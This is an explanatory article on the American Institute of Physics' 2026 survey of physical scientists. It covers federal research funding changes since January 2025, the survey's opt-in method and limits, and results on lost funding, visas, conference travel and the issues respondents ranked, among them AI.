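# The 2026 American Institute of Physics survey on funding cuts, public trust and AI

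## The American Institute of Physics and US research funding since January 2025

On August 31, 2026, the American Institute of Physics (AIP), a US federation of scientific societies, published a survey of more than 2,000 of their members. *Findings from the 2026 Cross-Society Survey* (Owens, White and Chu, 2026) reported that 19% of respondents had lost funding for planned work because of changes in federal policy or funding since January 2025. When asked to pick up to three of the most important issues facing science and engineering, 74% chose federal funding, 61% public trust in science and 49% artificial intelligence (AI).

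The respondents work mostly in the physical sciences, which here include physics, astronomy, chemistry, materials science and related fields, as well as medical physics and physics teaching. Their answers cover the first year and a half of Donald Trump's second presidency, which began on January 20, 2025. In that time, his administration changed how the federal government funds research and tightened the rules for foreign scientists and students coming to the United States.

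### AIP and its federation

Leaders of American physics founded AIP in 1931, when the Great Depression had left research short of money. According to AIP (2026), the Chemical Foundation encouraged them and paid the initial costs, and the founders mainly hoped to save money on printing journals and keeping membership lists.

Individual scientists join societies, which in turn belong to AIP. Sigma Pi Sigma's *AIP and its Member Societies* lists the ten Member Societies that form the core of the federation: the American Physical Society (APS), the American Astronomical Society (AAS), the American Association of Physics Teachers (AAPT), the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), the American Meteorological Society, the Acoustical Society of America, Optica, AVS, the crystallographers' society ACA and the Society of Rheology, whose members study how materials flow. More than a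 dozen Affiliates are more loosely tied to AIP. Any nonprofit, educational or government organization with similar aims can apply to become an Affiliate, and Affiliates can pay AIP to survey their members. AIP calls both groups its Member Organizations.

According to AIP, each Member Society appoints one director to AIP's board and two delegates to a Federation Assembly, which meets twice a year and advises the chief executive. AIP's own staff compiles statistics on education and employment in physics, keeps a historical archive, and publishes the magazine *Physics Today* and the policy news service FYI. A separately managed subsidiary, AIP Publishing, produces the scholarly journals.

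Much of the coverage of the survey is AIP's own. On the day of publication, AIP's FYI ran a news story by its reporter Lindsay McKenzie, *Funding Cuts, Public Trust, and AI Dominate Concerns for Physical Scientists* (McKenzie, 2026), and AIP's chief research officer, Trevor Owens, wrote a summary of the highlights. One of the few outside accounts, by Michele Hujber for SSTI, a nonprofit concerned with technology and regional economies, repeats the published percentages. AIP's shorter summaries need checking against the tables. AIP (2026) wrote in its August newsletter that most respondents reported "negative or adverse impacts" from federal policy changes. That fits the answers about recruiting foreign talent to the US, but 61% of respondents chose "no impact" when asked about their own employment and work.

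AIP also has a stake in the subject. In AIP's *Protecting and Advancing the Physical Sciences; New Research Agenda Meets the Moment* (2026), Francis Slakey of APS said that AIP's research would help inform the Member Organizations' advocacy, and Roohi Dalal of AAS said that her society had already based advocacy on AIP's graduate admissions data. An interested party can still produce an accurate survey, and AIP printed the questionnaire with the result tables, so readers can compare each percentage with the wording of the question.

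### How federal money reaches a physical scientist

The process starts with a budget request from the president, such as the *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) issued on April 3, 2026. The request does not bind Congress. House and Senate committees write their own spending bills, and the resulting law gives each agency an appropriation, a sum for one fiscal year. Fiscal year (FY) 2027 runs from October 1, 2026, to September 30, 2027. Several bills fund science. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* covers NSF and NASA along with the Department of Justice and the census, while other bills fund the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). When Congress misses the October deadline, it usually passes a continuing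 resolution, a stopgap law that extends the previous year's funding for weeks or months.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, then releases the money to the agencies. Four of them matter most to the people in AIP's survey:

- NSF, the main federal funder of university research in the physical sciences. About 80% of its money goes to colleges and universities, according to Widder (2026), in *IMHO*.
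- The Department of Energy, which supports university groups and also the national laboratories.
- NASA, which pays for space missions and for research that uses their data.
- NIH, which funds biomedical research, including work by medical physicists.

An agency announces what kind of research it wants to fund. A scientist writes a proposal, and the university submits it. Other scientists in the field judge its merit in a step called peer review. A program officer at the agency weighs their opinions and recommends which proposals to fund. The agency then makes an award for several years, usually to the university. The award pays for graduate students, postdoctoral researchers, technicians, equipment and travel to conferences. Part of it, called indirect costs, goes to the university for buildings and administration.

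A scientist can lose funding at any of these stages, even in a year when Congress has cut nothing. OMB can release funds late. An agency can hold money back, make fewer awards or terminate existing ones. It can also switch to forward funding, which means paying for all the years of a grant at the start instead of year by year. Suppose an agency has $3 million a year for three-year grants that each cost $100,000 a year. Paying year by year, it supports 30 grants at a time and starts ten new ones annually. If it switches to forward funding, it still owes $2 million to the 20 grants under way. The remaining $1 million covers only three new grants, so seven fewer research groups get one that year, even though the agency's budget is the same.

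### What changed after January 20, 2025

The first changes affected existing grants and agency staff. *Physical Science Careers Disrupted* (Owens, 2025) reported that by September 2025 the administration had terminated grants, begun to shrink the agencies' workforces, altered visa and immigration policy and proposed deep cuts to science programs. *US science in 2026* (e-mc2.gr, 2026), a reposted news article, said that thousands of government scientists were fired and billions of dollars in grants cancelled in the first year, and that many of the measures were being contested in court. In one such case, a judge temporarily barred the administration from fining the University of California or cutting its federal funding, according to *The Week of Nov 24, 2025* (AIP, 2025). The administration had sought nearly $1.2 billion from the university in a deal to restore terminated grants at its Los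 Angeles campus.

Congress resisted part of this. The stopgap law that ended the government shutdown of autumn 2025 reversed recent layoffs and barred new ones until January 30, 2026, according to *Gil on the Hill*, a column from the Federation of American Scientists. The law also kept an existing ban on changes to indirect cost rates. In January 2026 lawmakers agreed on science budgets for the year that were close to the previous level. *Congress set to reject Trump’s major budget cuts* (Mervis, 2026) reported that the agreed bill cut NSF's budget by 3.4%, compared with the 55% Trump had requested.

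The dispute then moved from how much money to appropriate to whether the agencies would spend it. APS News (2026), the American Physical Society's newspaper, wrote in the spring that OMB had been unusually slow to release money to NSF and NIH, and that NASA's funds had come with new restrictions. In October, after AIP had published its survey, Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quoted a *New York Times* report that NSF had withheld about a fifth of its main research budget over the past year. Staff losses also continued. In a letter to senators that AIP reported, the American Association for the Advancement of Science said NSF's staff had fallen by 30%.

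Immigration rules changed at the same time as the grants. During 2025, AIP's researchers wrote a primer for the societies on a $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, which US employers use to hire foreign specialists. In November they described further plans to change the rules for international students. APS (2025) sent its colleagues overseas a letter on August 14, 2025, because many of them had asked what the society was doing about recent US policy. The letter said the policy had "raised serious concerns".

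The widest-reaching proposal was a draft rule for all federal grants, which OMB published on May 29, 2026. It drew 496,769 public comments. An analysis by the news site STAT and researchers at the University of North Carolina classed about 95% of the comments then available as opposed, according to MichBio's *Congress Approves Delay of OMB Grant Overhaul* (2026). Advocacy groups had campaigned for people to comment, so the share reflects how well opponents organized and is not a measure of public opinion. OMB wanted the rule in force by October 1, but Congress passed a continuing resolution, signed by Trump on September 2, that delays it until December 11 and holds spending at FY 2026 levels, according to AAMC's *President Signs Continuing Resolution Extending FY26 Funding to December* (2026).

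AIP ran its survey in the summer of 2026, after OMB had published the rule and before Trump signed the law delaying it. Respondents could not know whether the rule would take effect, and this is still undecided in early December 2026. Ngun (2026), writing for the advocacy group Stand Up for Science in *Protecting Research in the Final Stretch of 2026*, reported that several agencies had put parts of the rule into their own award terms without waiting for it, though NSF had scaled some of this back. Next year's budget is also unsettled. McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, described Senate drafts with small increases for NSF and for NASA's science programs, whereas House appropriators had backed cuts of 20% and 17%, respectively. NSF has no confirmed director, its acting head leaves at the end of the year, and Jim O'Neill's nomination as director stalled in November,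 according to AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026).

### The administration's reasons and the societies' objections

Trump made his case for changing the grant system in Executive Order 14332 of August 7, 2025, published in full in the Federal Register as *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025). He argued that every tax dollar should improve American lives or advance American interests, and that many grants do neither. He cited an unnamed study as showing that more than a quarter of new NSF grants in 2024 went to diversity programs "and other far-left initiatives". His less partisan complaints were that outside researchers cannot reproduce a significant proportion of federally funded results, that much of a university grant pays for facilities and administration, that complex applications favor institutions with lawyers and technical experts, and that agencies duplicate one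 another's work.

To remedy this, the order gives political appointees a role in deciding each discretionary grant. A senior appointee or their designee must review awards before the agency issues them, using "independent judgment" instead of routinely deferring to others. Awards must, where applicable, "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". Peer review may continue as long as its recommendations remain advisory. Agencies must also write grant terms that let them end an award for convenience, for instance when it no longer advances agency priorities. Some provisions address the less partisan complaints by requiring plain language in funding announcements, favoring institutions with lower indirect costs, and spreading awards among more recipients instead of "repeat players".

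The Office of Management and Budget's draft rule, *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), would write much of the order into federal regulations. According to its summary, the rule aims to promote transparency and accountability, prevent waste and unlawful discrimination, and reduce the burden on recipients. The administration's senior science adviser told lawmakers in July that federal research funding would decline in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026).

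APS led the physicists' opposition to the rule. Its president, Brad Marston, and chief executive, Jonathan Bagger, wrote in a June 4 letter that the proposals "would let political preference override expert peer review", according to the editor's note in APS News' *White House plan to take over federal grantmaking draws criticism* (2026). In its *Comment on Office of Management and Budget proposed rule* (2026), APS objects that appointees could veto any research that conflicts with an administration's ideology, and that agencies could end a grant midway without a detailed explanation. Every agency would face the kind of restriction that now keeps NASA from working directly with China. The rule would also generally limit research awards to US entities, and APS fears that the approvals needed for international exceptions could isolate US researchers from global projects such as CERN, the European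 particle physics laboratory. Grants could no longer pay for publication charges, conferences or society memberships except under narrow conditions.

That last objection concerns the societies' own income, since they sell journals, meetings and memberships. The objection to political review does not depend on that income. Both sides accept that experts should read proposals, but their main disagreement is over whether an official who answers to the president may overrule the experts on policy grounds. The administration regards this power as democratic control of public money, and APS regards it as the end of selection by merit.

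AAS, AAPT, AAPM, Optica and SPIE (the optics society) joined APS in the campaign. A year earlier the societies had been less united. *Advocacy for Physics and for Physicists* (2025) contrasted the American Geophysical Union, which had opposed the administration openly, with many others that remained "somewhat circumspect". One of these was the American Chemical Society, whose chair commented on the society's work in March 2025 without naming the administration. By the summer of 2026, several of the societies that sent AIP's questionnaire to their members were also asking for comments against the rule, which gave members who cared about the subject another reason to open the email.

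### Opt-in surveys and probability samples

How much that matters depends on how a survey finds its respondents. In a probability sample, researchers draw names at random from a known list, such as a society's membership roll. Each person's chance of selection is known, so the researchers can estimate a figure for the whole membership and state a margin of error. In an opt-in survey, anyone who receives an open invitation can answer, and nobody knows how likely each person was to take part.

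In a hypothetical society of 10,000 members, 1,000 (10%) have lost a grant. If 500 members are chosen at random and all of them answer a survey, about 50 will report a lost grant, which gives an estimate of 10% with a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. If the society instead emails a link to everyone, those who lost a grant may be more likely to reply because the subject is painful to them. If 20% of them reply (200 people) but only 5% of the other 9,000 do (450 people), the survey will have more answers than the random sample, but 31% of them will report a lost grant, about three times the true share. The survey could also underestimate the losses, for example if scientists who lost their jobs have let their membership lapse and never get the email. Collecting more answers the same way would not correct either error.

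Random selection only partly prevents bias when many people don't respond. In 2022 APS hired AIP's statisticians to survey a random sample of its members about their work with the public, and 2,208 people replied, 23.7% of those invited. Members who enjoy such work may have been more likely to answer. But because the statisticians knew whom they had invited, they could calculate a response rate. The 2026 survey collected about as many responses through an open link that the societies passed on to their members. Its invitation page, AIP's *2026 Career, Work, and Current Issues Survey* (2026), warned that people might hear from several societies and asked them to respond only once.

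## How the AIP survey was run and whom it reached

Owens (2026), in *Careers, Identity, and Change Across the Physical Sciences*, writes that AIP designed the survey because the participating societies wanted to know more about their members' jobs, needs and professional identities. In summer 2026 AIP invited its Member Organizations to take part, and eleven did. Each sent its members AIP's link to an online questionnaire. Six of the eleven are core Member Societies: APS, AAS, AAPT, AAPM, ACA and the Society of Rheology. The other five are SPIE, the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, the American Society for Gravitational and Space Research, the Microscopy Society of America and the Society of Vacuum Coaters.

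The survey link opened a page where AIP promised confidentiality and estimated that the survey would take 10 to 15 minutes. AIP also described the present there as a "time of significant change in funding, policy, and workforce dynamics", which may have encouraged people with something to report on those subjects to continue. The questionnaire began with questions about profession, degree, employment and society memberships. Next came questions about how federal policy had affected the respondent and which issues mattered most, followed by country of residence, citizenship and gender.

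The survey had 2,384 people answer at least part of it, and 2,172 finished it. The published tables cover the 2,249 who named a society they belonged to. Owens and colleagues describe this group once as members of a participating society and once as members of any AIP Member Organization, and they don't say how many belonged only to a society that had not sent out the link. The totals vary from table to table because people skipped questions. For example, 2,185 people answered the question about lost funding and 2,106 answered the one about the most important issues.

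### Why there is no response rate

The survey's response rate cannot be calculated because AIP has not published how many people were invited. Adding up the societies' mailing lists would not give that number, since 23% of respondents belong to more than one Member Organization and may have received several invitations. Members could also forward the link, and Owens and colleagues say they cannot tell how any respondent got it.

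If APS emailed its whole membership, which its *2025 Annual Report* puts at 50,864, all 2,384 replies would amount to less than 5% of the people invited. But a society might instead have put the link in a newsletter that few members opened, and a much larger share of those who saw the invitation may then have responded.

AIP's researchers write that the results "may not be representative of the entire AIP community" and that the findings describe only the people who took part. Owens adds that participation varied among the societies. AIP's own news story had a less careful headline, which attributed the concerns to "Physical Scientists" in general.

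### Earlier surveys of society members

AIP has run stricter surveys than this one. In spring 1979, it mailed a one-page questionnaire to a small random sample of the US members of its then nine Member Societies. After a single mailing, 61% had replied, and response rates varied little between societies, from 54% to 65%.

The 1981 survey was larger. *Scientific employment in a tightening economy* (Porter and Czujko, *Physics Today*, February 1983) describes a random sample of over one-sixth of the roughly 50,000 members in the US and Canada, or more than 8,000 people. The sample included a smaller group whom AIP had followed since 1979, so Porter and Czujko could measure how much salaries had risen for people who stayed with the same employer. With a similar group in 2026, AIP could have compared the same scientists' funding before and after January 2025. Instead, respondents had to recall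 what they had lost and judge whether federal policy was the cause.

By 1992 AIP was surveying the members of ten societies every two years. The last such survey before 2026 seems to have been the one used for AIP's *Society Membership Profile* (2004), a set of tables on US residents in the ten Member Societies. In its August newsletter, AIP called the 2026 survey its first multi-society survey since then. AIP's online description of the 2004 profile gives no sampling method. The sample may have been random, as in 1979 and 1981, but that is a guess. In any case, Owens says the 2004 and 2026 surveys are not directly comparable.

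APS has continued to survey its own members, often with AIP's help. For *2001 APS US Membership Survey*, Chu and Henly (2001) emailed 6,776 US members on March 22 and sent a reminder on April 4 to those who had not answered. (Raymond Chu also co-wrote the 2026 report with two others.) To keep the survey short, they gave most people only some of the questions. Response rates were 47% and 45% for the two short forms and 41% for the full questionnaire, even though a faulty server lost some of the first day's replies.

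In a 2009 APS survey of student members, reminders raised the response rate from 18% after the first mailing to 46% after three. AIP could not send reminders only to people who hadn't answered its 2026 survey, because it did not know who had been invited.

Response rates had fallen by the time APS (2015) sent a survey to a random 30% of its members. Only 22.1% replied, with rates of 31% among those abroad and 17% among those in the US. APS reported a margin of error of 1.87 percentage points but was more concerned about whether the people who replied resembled the rest of the membership.

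| Survey | People contacted | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| AIP, 1979 | Random sample of US members of nine societies | 61% |
| APS, 1996 | US members, on paper | 49% |
| Chu and Henly, 2001 | 6,776 US members of APS | 45% |
| Chu, Dollison and Czujko (2009), survey of 2008 | 3,657 regular APS members in the US | 45% |
| APS, 2009 | 8,594 student members of APS | 46% |
| APS, 2015 | 12,086 APS members worldwide | 22.1% |
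| Owens and colleagues, 2026 | Anyone with the link | Unknown |

Even at a 22% response rate, researchers who drew a random sample know who didn't reply and can compare them with those who did. For an open link, the best available check is to compare the respondents with what a society already knows about its members, as the 2015 report recommends.

### Who answered

Of the respondents to the 2026 survey, 36% belong to APS, 34% to AAS, 22% to AAPT and 18% to AAPM. The shares add up to more than 100% because some respondents belong to more than one society. When asked for their main professional identity, 27% chose astronomer or astrophysicist, 25% physicist, 16% medical physicist and 12% educator. Most (78%) have a doctorate. Two-thirds work full time, 21% are retired and 5% are students. About 12% live outside the US.

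Students make up a smaller share of respondents than of the societies' members. They are 23% of the members counted in AAS's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) and at least 17% of APS's members. The question's wording may explain part of the gap, because a doctoral student with a paid research post could reasonably answer "employed". The question also asked about status on December 31, 2025, so someone who lost a job the following spring would still be counted as employed.

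The representation of members abroad is harder to assess because they make up 22% of APS but only 10% of AAS. A sample with this many astronomers should have a smaller share of them than APS does.

Respondents from industry are also few, with 10% of those employed working for private companies, compared with 31% of members in 1981. The federation has changed in 45 years, but it also matters that the American Meteorological Society, the Acoustical Society of America, AVS and Optica did not send out the survey. Porter and Czujko found that members of the last three worked mainly in industry. By the counts O'Riordan presented for AIP in *Sustainability of Scientific Society Business Models* (2016), the four societies had about 43,000 members, over a third of the combined membership of the ten Member Societies. A few of these people answered anyway, presumably through another society, since 2%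 of respondents belong to Optica.

### How much of each society the survey covered

About 810 of the 2,249 respondents (36%) were APS members, and about 765 (34%) were AAS members. The survey reached unequal shares of the two societies' total memberships.

| Society | Respondents (approx.) | Members | Respondents per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAS | 765 | 7,376 (July 2024) | 10.4 |
| Society of Rheology | 90 | 900 (2016) | 10 |
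| AAPT | 495 | 8,300 (2016) | 6.0 |
| AAPM | 405 | 9,455 (society's website) | 4.3 |
| ACA | 90 | 2,100 (2016) | 4.3 |
| APS | 810 | 50,864 (2025) | 1.6 |

The membership counts for AAS and APS come from their annual reports, and the AAPM count comes from its website. The counts for AAPT, ACA and the Society of Rheology are older figures from O'Riordan, so those rows are less certain. An AAS member was between six and seven times as likely to be in the survey as an APS member, a difference too large for a few years' change in membership to explain. The APS invitation may have brought in even fewer people than the table suggests, because some of the 810 APS members also belong to another society and may have used its link.

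### How the mix of respondents affects the funding figure

Uneven coverage distorts a result only if the overrepresented group answers the question differently from other respondents. Nobody outside AIP can check whether this affected the finding that 19% lost funding, because the published tables give that figure only for all respondents together. AIP promised each participating society its own aggregate results, so it could publish a comparison by society.

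According to AIP's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), more than 100,000 people belong to the Member Societies, so AAS members make up about 7% of that membership, compared with 34% of the sample. This difference could make the survey's figure for lost funding too high or too low. Suppose, for illustration, that 29% of AAS members lost funding, but only 14% of everyone else did. The survey would show 19%, while the true figure for the federation would be about 15%. If instead 9% of AAS members and 24% of everyone else lost funding, the survey would again show 19%, but the true figure would be about 23%. The published data fit both cases, though the first seems more likely because astronomy depends heavily on NASA and NSF.

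Medical physicists are also overrepresented, but they probably lower the figure for lost funding. AAPM members make up about 9% of the federation's core and 18% of the sample. Many work in hospitals, where patient care pays their salaries and a cut in research grants may not affect them. If, for example, 5% of AAPM members and 22% of the others had lost funding, the survey would show 19%, while the true figure would be a little over 20%.

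Retirees also lower the figure. The funding question went to everyone, including the 21% who are retired, and most retired people have no grant to lose. If none of them had lost funding, the 19% would equal 24% of those still working or studying. The real number is probably somewhat lower, because some retired professors still run funded projects and others may have lost a grant in 2025 before retiring.

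Statisticians can correct for such imbalances by weighting, which counts each astronomer's answer less and each answer from an underrepresented group more. AIP's percentages appear to be unweighted. Weighting would help with the mix of societies and ages, but not with members' differing motives for answering, because correcting for those would require information about the people who ignored the link.

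Nineteen percent of 2,185 is about 415 people, so if the respondents answered truthfully, several hundred members of these societies believe they lost funding for planned work because of federal changes. The survey is good evidence of that, but much weaker evidence of what share of all physical scientists believe the same.

### What the significance tests mean

Owens and colleagues give no margin of error. The standard formula would give 1.6 percentage points for the 19% figure, but that would be misleading because the formula assumes a random sample. In the invented examples above, changing only the mix of societies moved the figure by four points.

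The report marks many differences between respondents in the US and abroad as statistically significant at the 5% level. For instance, 76% of those in the US chose federal funding as a top issue, compared with 57% of those abroad. A significance test estimates how often a gap at least that large would arise by chance if the two groups were really alike. The usual interpretation assumes that the sample was selected at random, but this survey's sample was not.

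Among the 2,106 people who answered the question, where they lived was still connected with what they chose. If the labels "US" and "abroad" were shuffled among them at random, the two percentages would differ by less than about 6 points in 95% of the shuffles, and a gap as large as the observed 19 points would almost never occur.

The same gap may not exist among all members. In the US, people worried about grants may have been the most likely to open the link, while abroad it may have appealed most to people who had given up a trip to an American conference. These different motives could produce a gap between the two groups of respondents even if US members and members abroad would, as a whole, have answered alike.

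The table of important issues compares the two groups on twelve items, and Owens and colleagues mention no adjustment for multiple tests. If the groups were identical, 0.6 of the twelve differences would be expected to be significant at the 5% level by chance. They mark eight as significant, which is far more. With only 262 people in the group abroad, even the 7-point difference on AI (48% in the US, 55% abroad) is not marked as significant, but this is not evidence that the two groups agree about it.

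## What respondents said about lost funding, recruitment, travel and the most important issues

AIP asked whether "changes in federal policy or funding" since January 1, 2025, had affected respondents' employment or work opportunities. Respondents could select one or more of four possible effects, or choose "no impact", "I don't know" or "prefer not to respond". Owens and colleagues report the answers of 2,185 people, without separate figures for respondents in the US and abroad.

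| Answer | Share | People (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| No impact | 61% | 1,330 |
| Lost funding for a planned activity, such as a grant or contract | 19% | 415 |
| I don't know | 12% | 260 |
| Reduced work hours or responsibilities | 4% | 90 |
| Prefer not to respond | 4% | 90 |
| Lost a job or position | 2% | 45 |
| Retired or took a buyout earlier than intended | 2% | 45 |

The shares add up to 104% because some people ticked more than one box. "No impact", "I don't know" and "prefer not to respond" account for 77%, so at least about 23% of respondents reported one or more of the four effects. The shares for those effects sum to 27%, so at most 27% did. The great majority of the people affected had lost funding, and few had lost a job. Among people who had not retired, as many as 24% may have lost funding.

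### What "lost funding" covers

According to the subheading of McKenzie's news story for AIP, nearly a fifth of physical scientists had "lost federal funding". AIP had asked whether people lost any funding, federal or not, because of changes in federal policy or funding. Most of the lost money was probably federal, since federal agencies pay for so much research in these fields. But a university that expects smaller payments for indirect costs might cancel its own seed grants, and a company that loses a NASA contract might stop funding a university group. Scientists in either position could correctly report a loss without having lost a federal grant.

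The question also left out the word "US", which AIP included in later questions. Germany, Canada and Australia have federal governments too, so a few respondents abroad may have been thinking of their own.

AIP did not ask how much money people had lost, when, or from which agency, so a terminated three-year grant counts the same as a canceled travel allowance. It is also unclear whether a proposal rejected in a year when the agency made fewer awards counts as lost funding, and respondents would have differed on this. Kei Koizumi, a science policy researcher at George Washington University, told McKenzie that many grants had been cut at the Department of Energy, NASA and NSF "and that is what we are seeing in these responses". He is probably right about the agencies, but he must have known that from elsewhere, because the survey did not collect that information.

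Respondents also had to judge the cause for themselves, and 12% did not know whether federal changes had affected them. That is more than the combined share who reported losing a job, retiring early or having their hours reduced. Some may have been waiting for a decision on a proposal. Another 4% declined to answer, which Owens takes as a sign that some people found the subject sensitive. Even if everyone in these two groups had been affected, the total would be 39%, well short of a majority.

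The format of the question may have made the figures too low. In *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, Lau and Kennedy (2019) tested tick lists for the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organization. They asked 4,581 US adults about unpleasant experiences such as losing a home to foreclosure. A randomly chosen half ticked items on a list, and the other half answered yes or no to each item. The yes-or-no figures were higher for all twelve experiences, by an average of 8 percentage points. For example, 63% answered yes to whether they or a close relative had lost a job and struggled to find another, while 51% ticked it on the list. Lau and Kennedy consider the higher figures more accurate, because people are more likely to leave out a misfortune than to invent one.

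AIP's respondents may likewise have stopped after ticking one effect. "Reduced work hours or responsibilities" was listed last of the four, after lost funding, so it was easy to miss. But people who had lost a grant may have been keener to take part in the survey, which would make the 19% too high. Nobody has measured either error in this survey, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

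### Recruitment and visas

Respondents agreed much more about recruiting scientists from other countries. AIP asked how US policies since January 20, 2025, had affected the recruitment of international science and engineering talent to the US. Of those living in the US, 74% chose a negative impact, 5% a positive impact or no change, and 21% did not know. Of those abroad, 56% chose a negative impact, 6% a positive impact or no change, and 38% did not know. The two groups differed mainly in how many people did not know. Among those who gave an opinion, 94% in the US and 90% abroad chose a negative impact.

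The questionnaire offered five answers from "very negative" to "very positive", but Owens and colleagues merged them for publication. Readers cannot tell how many people thought the damage was severe, or whether the 5% includes anyone who saw an improvement. The chart also omits the number of people who answered.

These answers are opinions about the country as a whole. Respondents could base them on direct experience, like a department head whose candidates had turned down offers, or on what they had read, like a retired teacher who had seen news of the new visa fee. Hujber, reporting on the survey for SSTI, wrote that 56% of respondents outside the US "had experienced a negative impact", but AIP had not asked them about their own experience. AIP's news service made a smaller error when it captioned the chart as showing the effect of visa and immigration policy. The question covered all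 US policies, and a foreign scientist might also stay away because there are fewer grants and jobs.

AIP also asked whether changes in visa or immigration policy since January 20, 2025 had affected respondents' own careers, and asked those who said yes whether the impact was positive or negative. Overall, 9% reported a negative impact. The share was 10% in universities and colleges and 8% in all other sectors combined, but the difference was not statistically significant.

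That 9% averages people with very different exposure to the policy. An American professor may suffer if a new postdoctoral researcher cannot get a visa, but someone who needs a visa to stay in the country has far more to lose. If, for example, 20% of respondents were not US citizens and 5% of the citizens reported harm, an overall figure of 9% would mean that 25% of the noncitizens reported harm. AIP asked respondents in the US about their citizenship, so it could calculate the actual rates for citizens and noncitizens in that group, but the report does not include those rates.

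### Conference travel

AIP asked whether US policy changes since January 20, 2025, had caused people to "change or cancel plans" to attend conferences in the US, and asked the same question about conferences elsewhere. Between 1,829 and 1,845 people in the US and just over 250 abroad answered each question. The last column below leaves out those who had no plans to attend.

| Respondents and conference | Changed plans | Did not change plans | Had no plans | Changed, among those with plans |
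|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living in the US, conference in the US | 21% | 57% | 23% | 27% |
| Living abroad, conference in the US | 44% | 31% | 25% | 59% |
| Living in the US, conference outside it | 19% | 32% | 49% | 37% |
| Living abroad, conference outside the US | 20% | 60% | 20% | 25% |

Owens and McKenzie both highlighted the 59% figure, which does not appear in the report's own tables. It is the 44% who changed their plans divided by the 75% who had any plans (44 plus 31), or about 113 of 192 people. Hujber gave the 44%, which is equally correct but describes all respondents abroad, including those who had no plans to come.

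The 59% is the better measure of how much US policy disrupted travel, though it depends on what people meant by having no plans. A German physicist who usually attends the APS meeting in March, but ruled it out early in 2025, might have ticked "no plans" and been left out of the calculation, which would make the figure too low. Changing plans could also mean giving a talk by video or staying for fewer days, rather than canceling the trip.

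McKenzie attributed the changed plans to "US visa and immigration policy changes". The questionnaire used only the phrase "US policy changes", and Owens kept that wording. Visas and fear of trouble at the border probably explain many of the canceled trips to the US, but not all the changes in the table. Among people who already lived in the US and planned to attend a conference there, 27% changed their plans, and US citizens don't need a visa for that. A quarter of those living abroad changed plans for conferences outside the US, where American entry rules don't apply. Likely reasons include lost travel money and the absence of a colleague or speaker who could no longer come from the US. AIP let people explain their answers in a text box but has not published the comments.

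### Whether most respondents were harmed

Most respondents chose "no impact" on the question about employment and work, so AIP's newsletter claim that most reported negative impacts must be based on something else.

One possibility is the recruitment question. If the groups in the US and abroad were about the same size for that question as for the others, roughly 72% of all respondents saw a negative impact on American science. But many readers of the newsletter would assume that most respondents had been harmed themselves.

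AIP may also have counted everyone who reported any personal effect in any answer. Up to 27% reported an effect on their work, 24% changed plans for a conference in the US, 19% changed plans for one elsewhere, and 9% reported harm to their careers from visa policy. The total would be 79% of respondents if no one belonged to more than one of these groups, but little more than a quarter if the same people reported most of the effects. The groups must overlap to some extent, because someone who has lost a grant often can't pay for travel either. AIP could calculate the total from the individual answers, but the published tables do not show that most respondents were harmed personally.

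McKenzie and Owens did both report that most people's employment had not been affected, although neither gave the figure. Hujber did.

### Encouraging young people

According to Owens, 54% of respondents would definitely recommend a career in the physical sciences to "interested and talented young people", 24% probably would and 18% possibly would, while 2% would not and 2% did not know. The share answering "definitely" was slightly higher outside the US (58%) than in the US (53%).

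Koizumi found this encouraging and told McKenzie that respondents seem to regard the present difficulties as temporary. He was an appointee in President Biden's White House science office from 2021 to 2025, according to his George Washington University faculty profile, *Kei Koizumi*. His explanation is plausible, but AIP did not ask how long people expected the disruption to last. A respondent might expect ten bad years and still recommend physics because it is interesting, or because a physics degree is useful in other jobs.

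The choice of answers also makes the result look more positive. "Possibly", "probably" and "definitely" all express some willingness, while the only negative answer was "No, not at all". People who would probably advise against such a career had no answer that fitted and may have settled for "possibly", so the 54% is more reliable than the 2%. But AIP gives no figure from before 2025 to compare the 54% with, so the share of physicists choosing "definitely" may have fallen sharply or hardly changed.

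### The most important issues

Near the end of the survey, AIP asked people for the three most important issues "impacting the science and engineering enterprise to you today". They could tick up to three of eleven issues or write in another. The table shows the answers of 1,844 people in the US and 262 abroad, along with each issue's place in the questionnaire.

| Issue | Place in printed list | US | Abroad | Overall |
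|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal funding for science | 6 | 76% | 57% | 74% |
| Public trust in science | 2 | 63% | 48% | 61% |
| Artificial intelligence | 1 | 48% | 55% | 49% |
| Educational pipeline for scientists | 4 | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Climate change | 3 | 17% | 23% | 18% |
| Research integrity | 9 | 15% | 24% | 16% |
| Eliminating barriers to access and opportunities | 5 | 15% | 16% | 15% |
| Visas for international scholars | 10 | 9% | 20% | 10% |
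| Visas for international students | 11 | 10% | 12% | 10% |
| Other funding for science | 8 | 6% | 12% | 7% |
| Indirect costs for government grants | 7 | 6% | 2% | 6% |
| Other | 12 | 5% | 7% | 5% |

Federal funding, public trust and AI ranked far ahead of the other issues among respondents both in the US and abroad. Among those abroad, AI came second, almost level with federal funding, which is unsurprising because most scientists outside the US do not depend on American grants.

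Almost everyone used all three choices. The overall shares add up to 294%, or an average of 2.9 issues per person. Because respondents had to leave out other issues, a low share does not mean that they thought an issue was unimportant. For example, only 10% chose visas for international students, although most respondents had just said that US policy was harming international recruitment.

The way AIP divided the subjects also affected the results. It split visas into two options, so people who cared about visas in general had to use two of their three choices or pick one group. Between 10% and 20% of all respondents, and between 20% and 32% of those abroad, chose at least one visa option. Indirect costs are part of federal funding, so someone worried about both could choose federal funding alone. AIP asked only which issues mattered most, so the results don't show which mattered least. Hujber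 nevertheless called the 6% for indirect costs surprisingly low and described it as the "issue of least concern".

### Issues and worries

AIP's coverage described the issues respondents chose as worries about the future, though AIP had asked about issues today. McKenzie wrote that "fading federal research spending" was physical scientists' "top concern for the future", and Owens called the three leading issues "concerns for the future". The option on the list was federal funding for science, with no mention of a decline. Respondents did not rank their three choices, so it is unknown how many would have put funding first.

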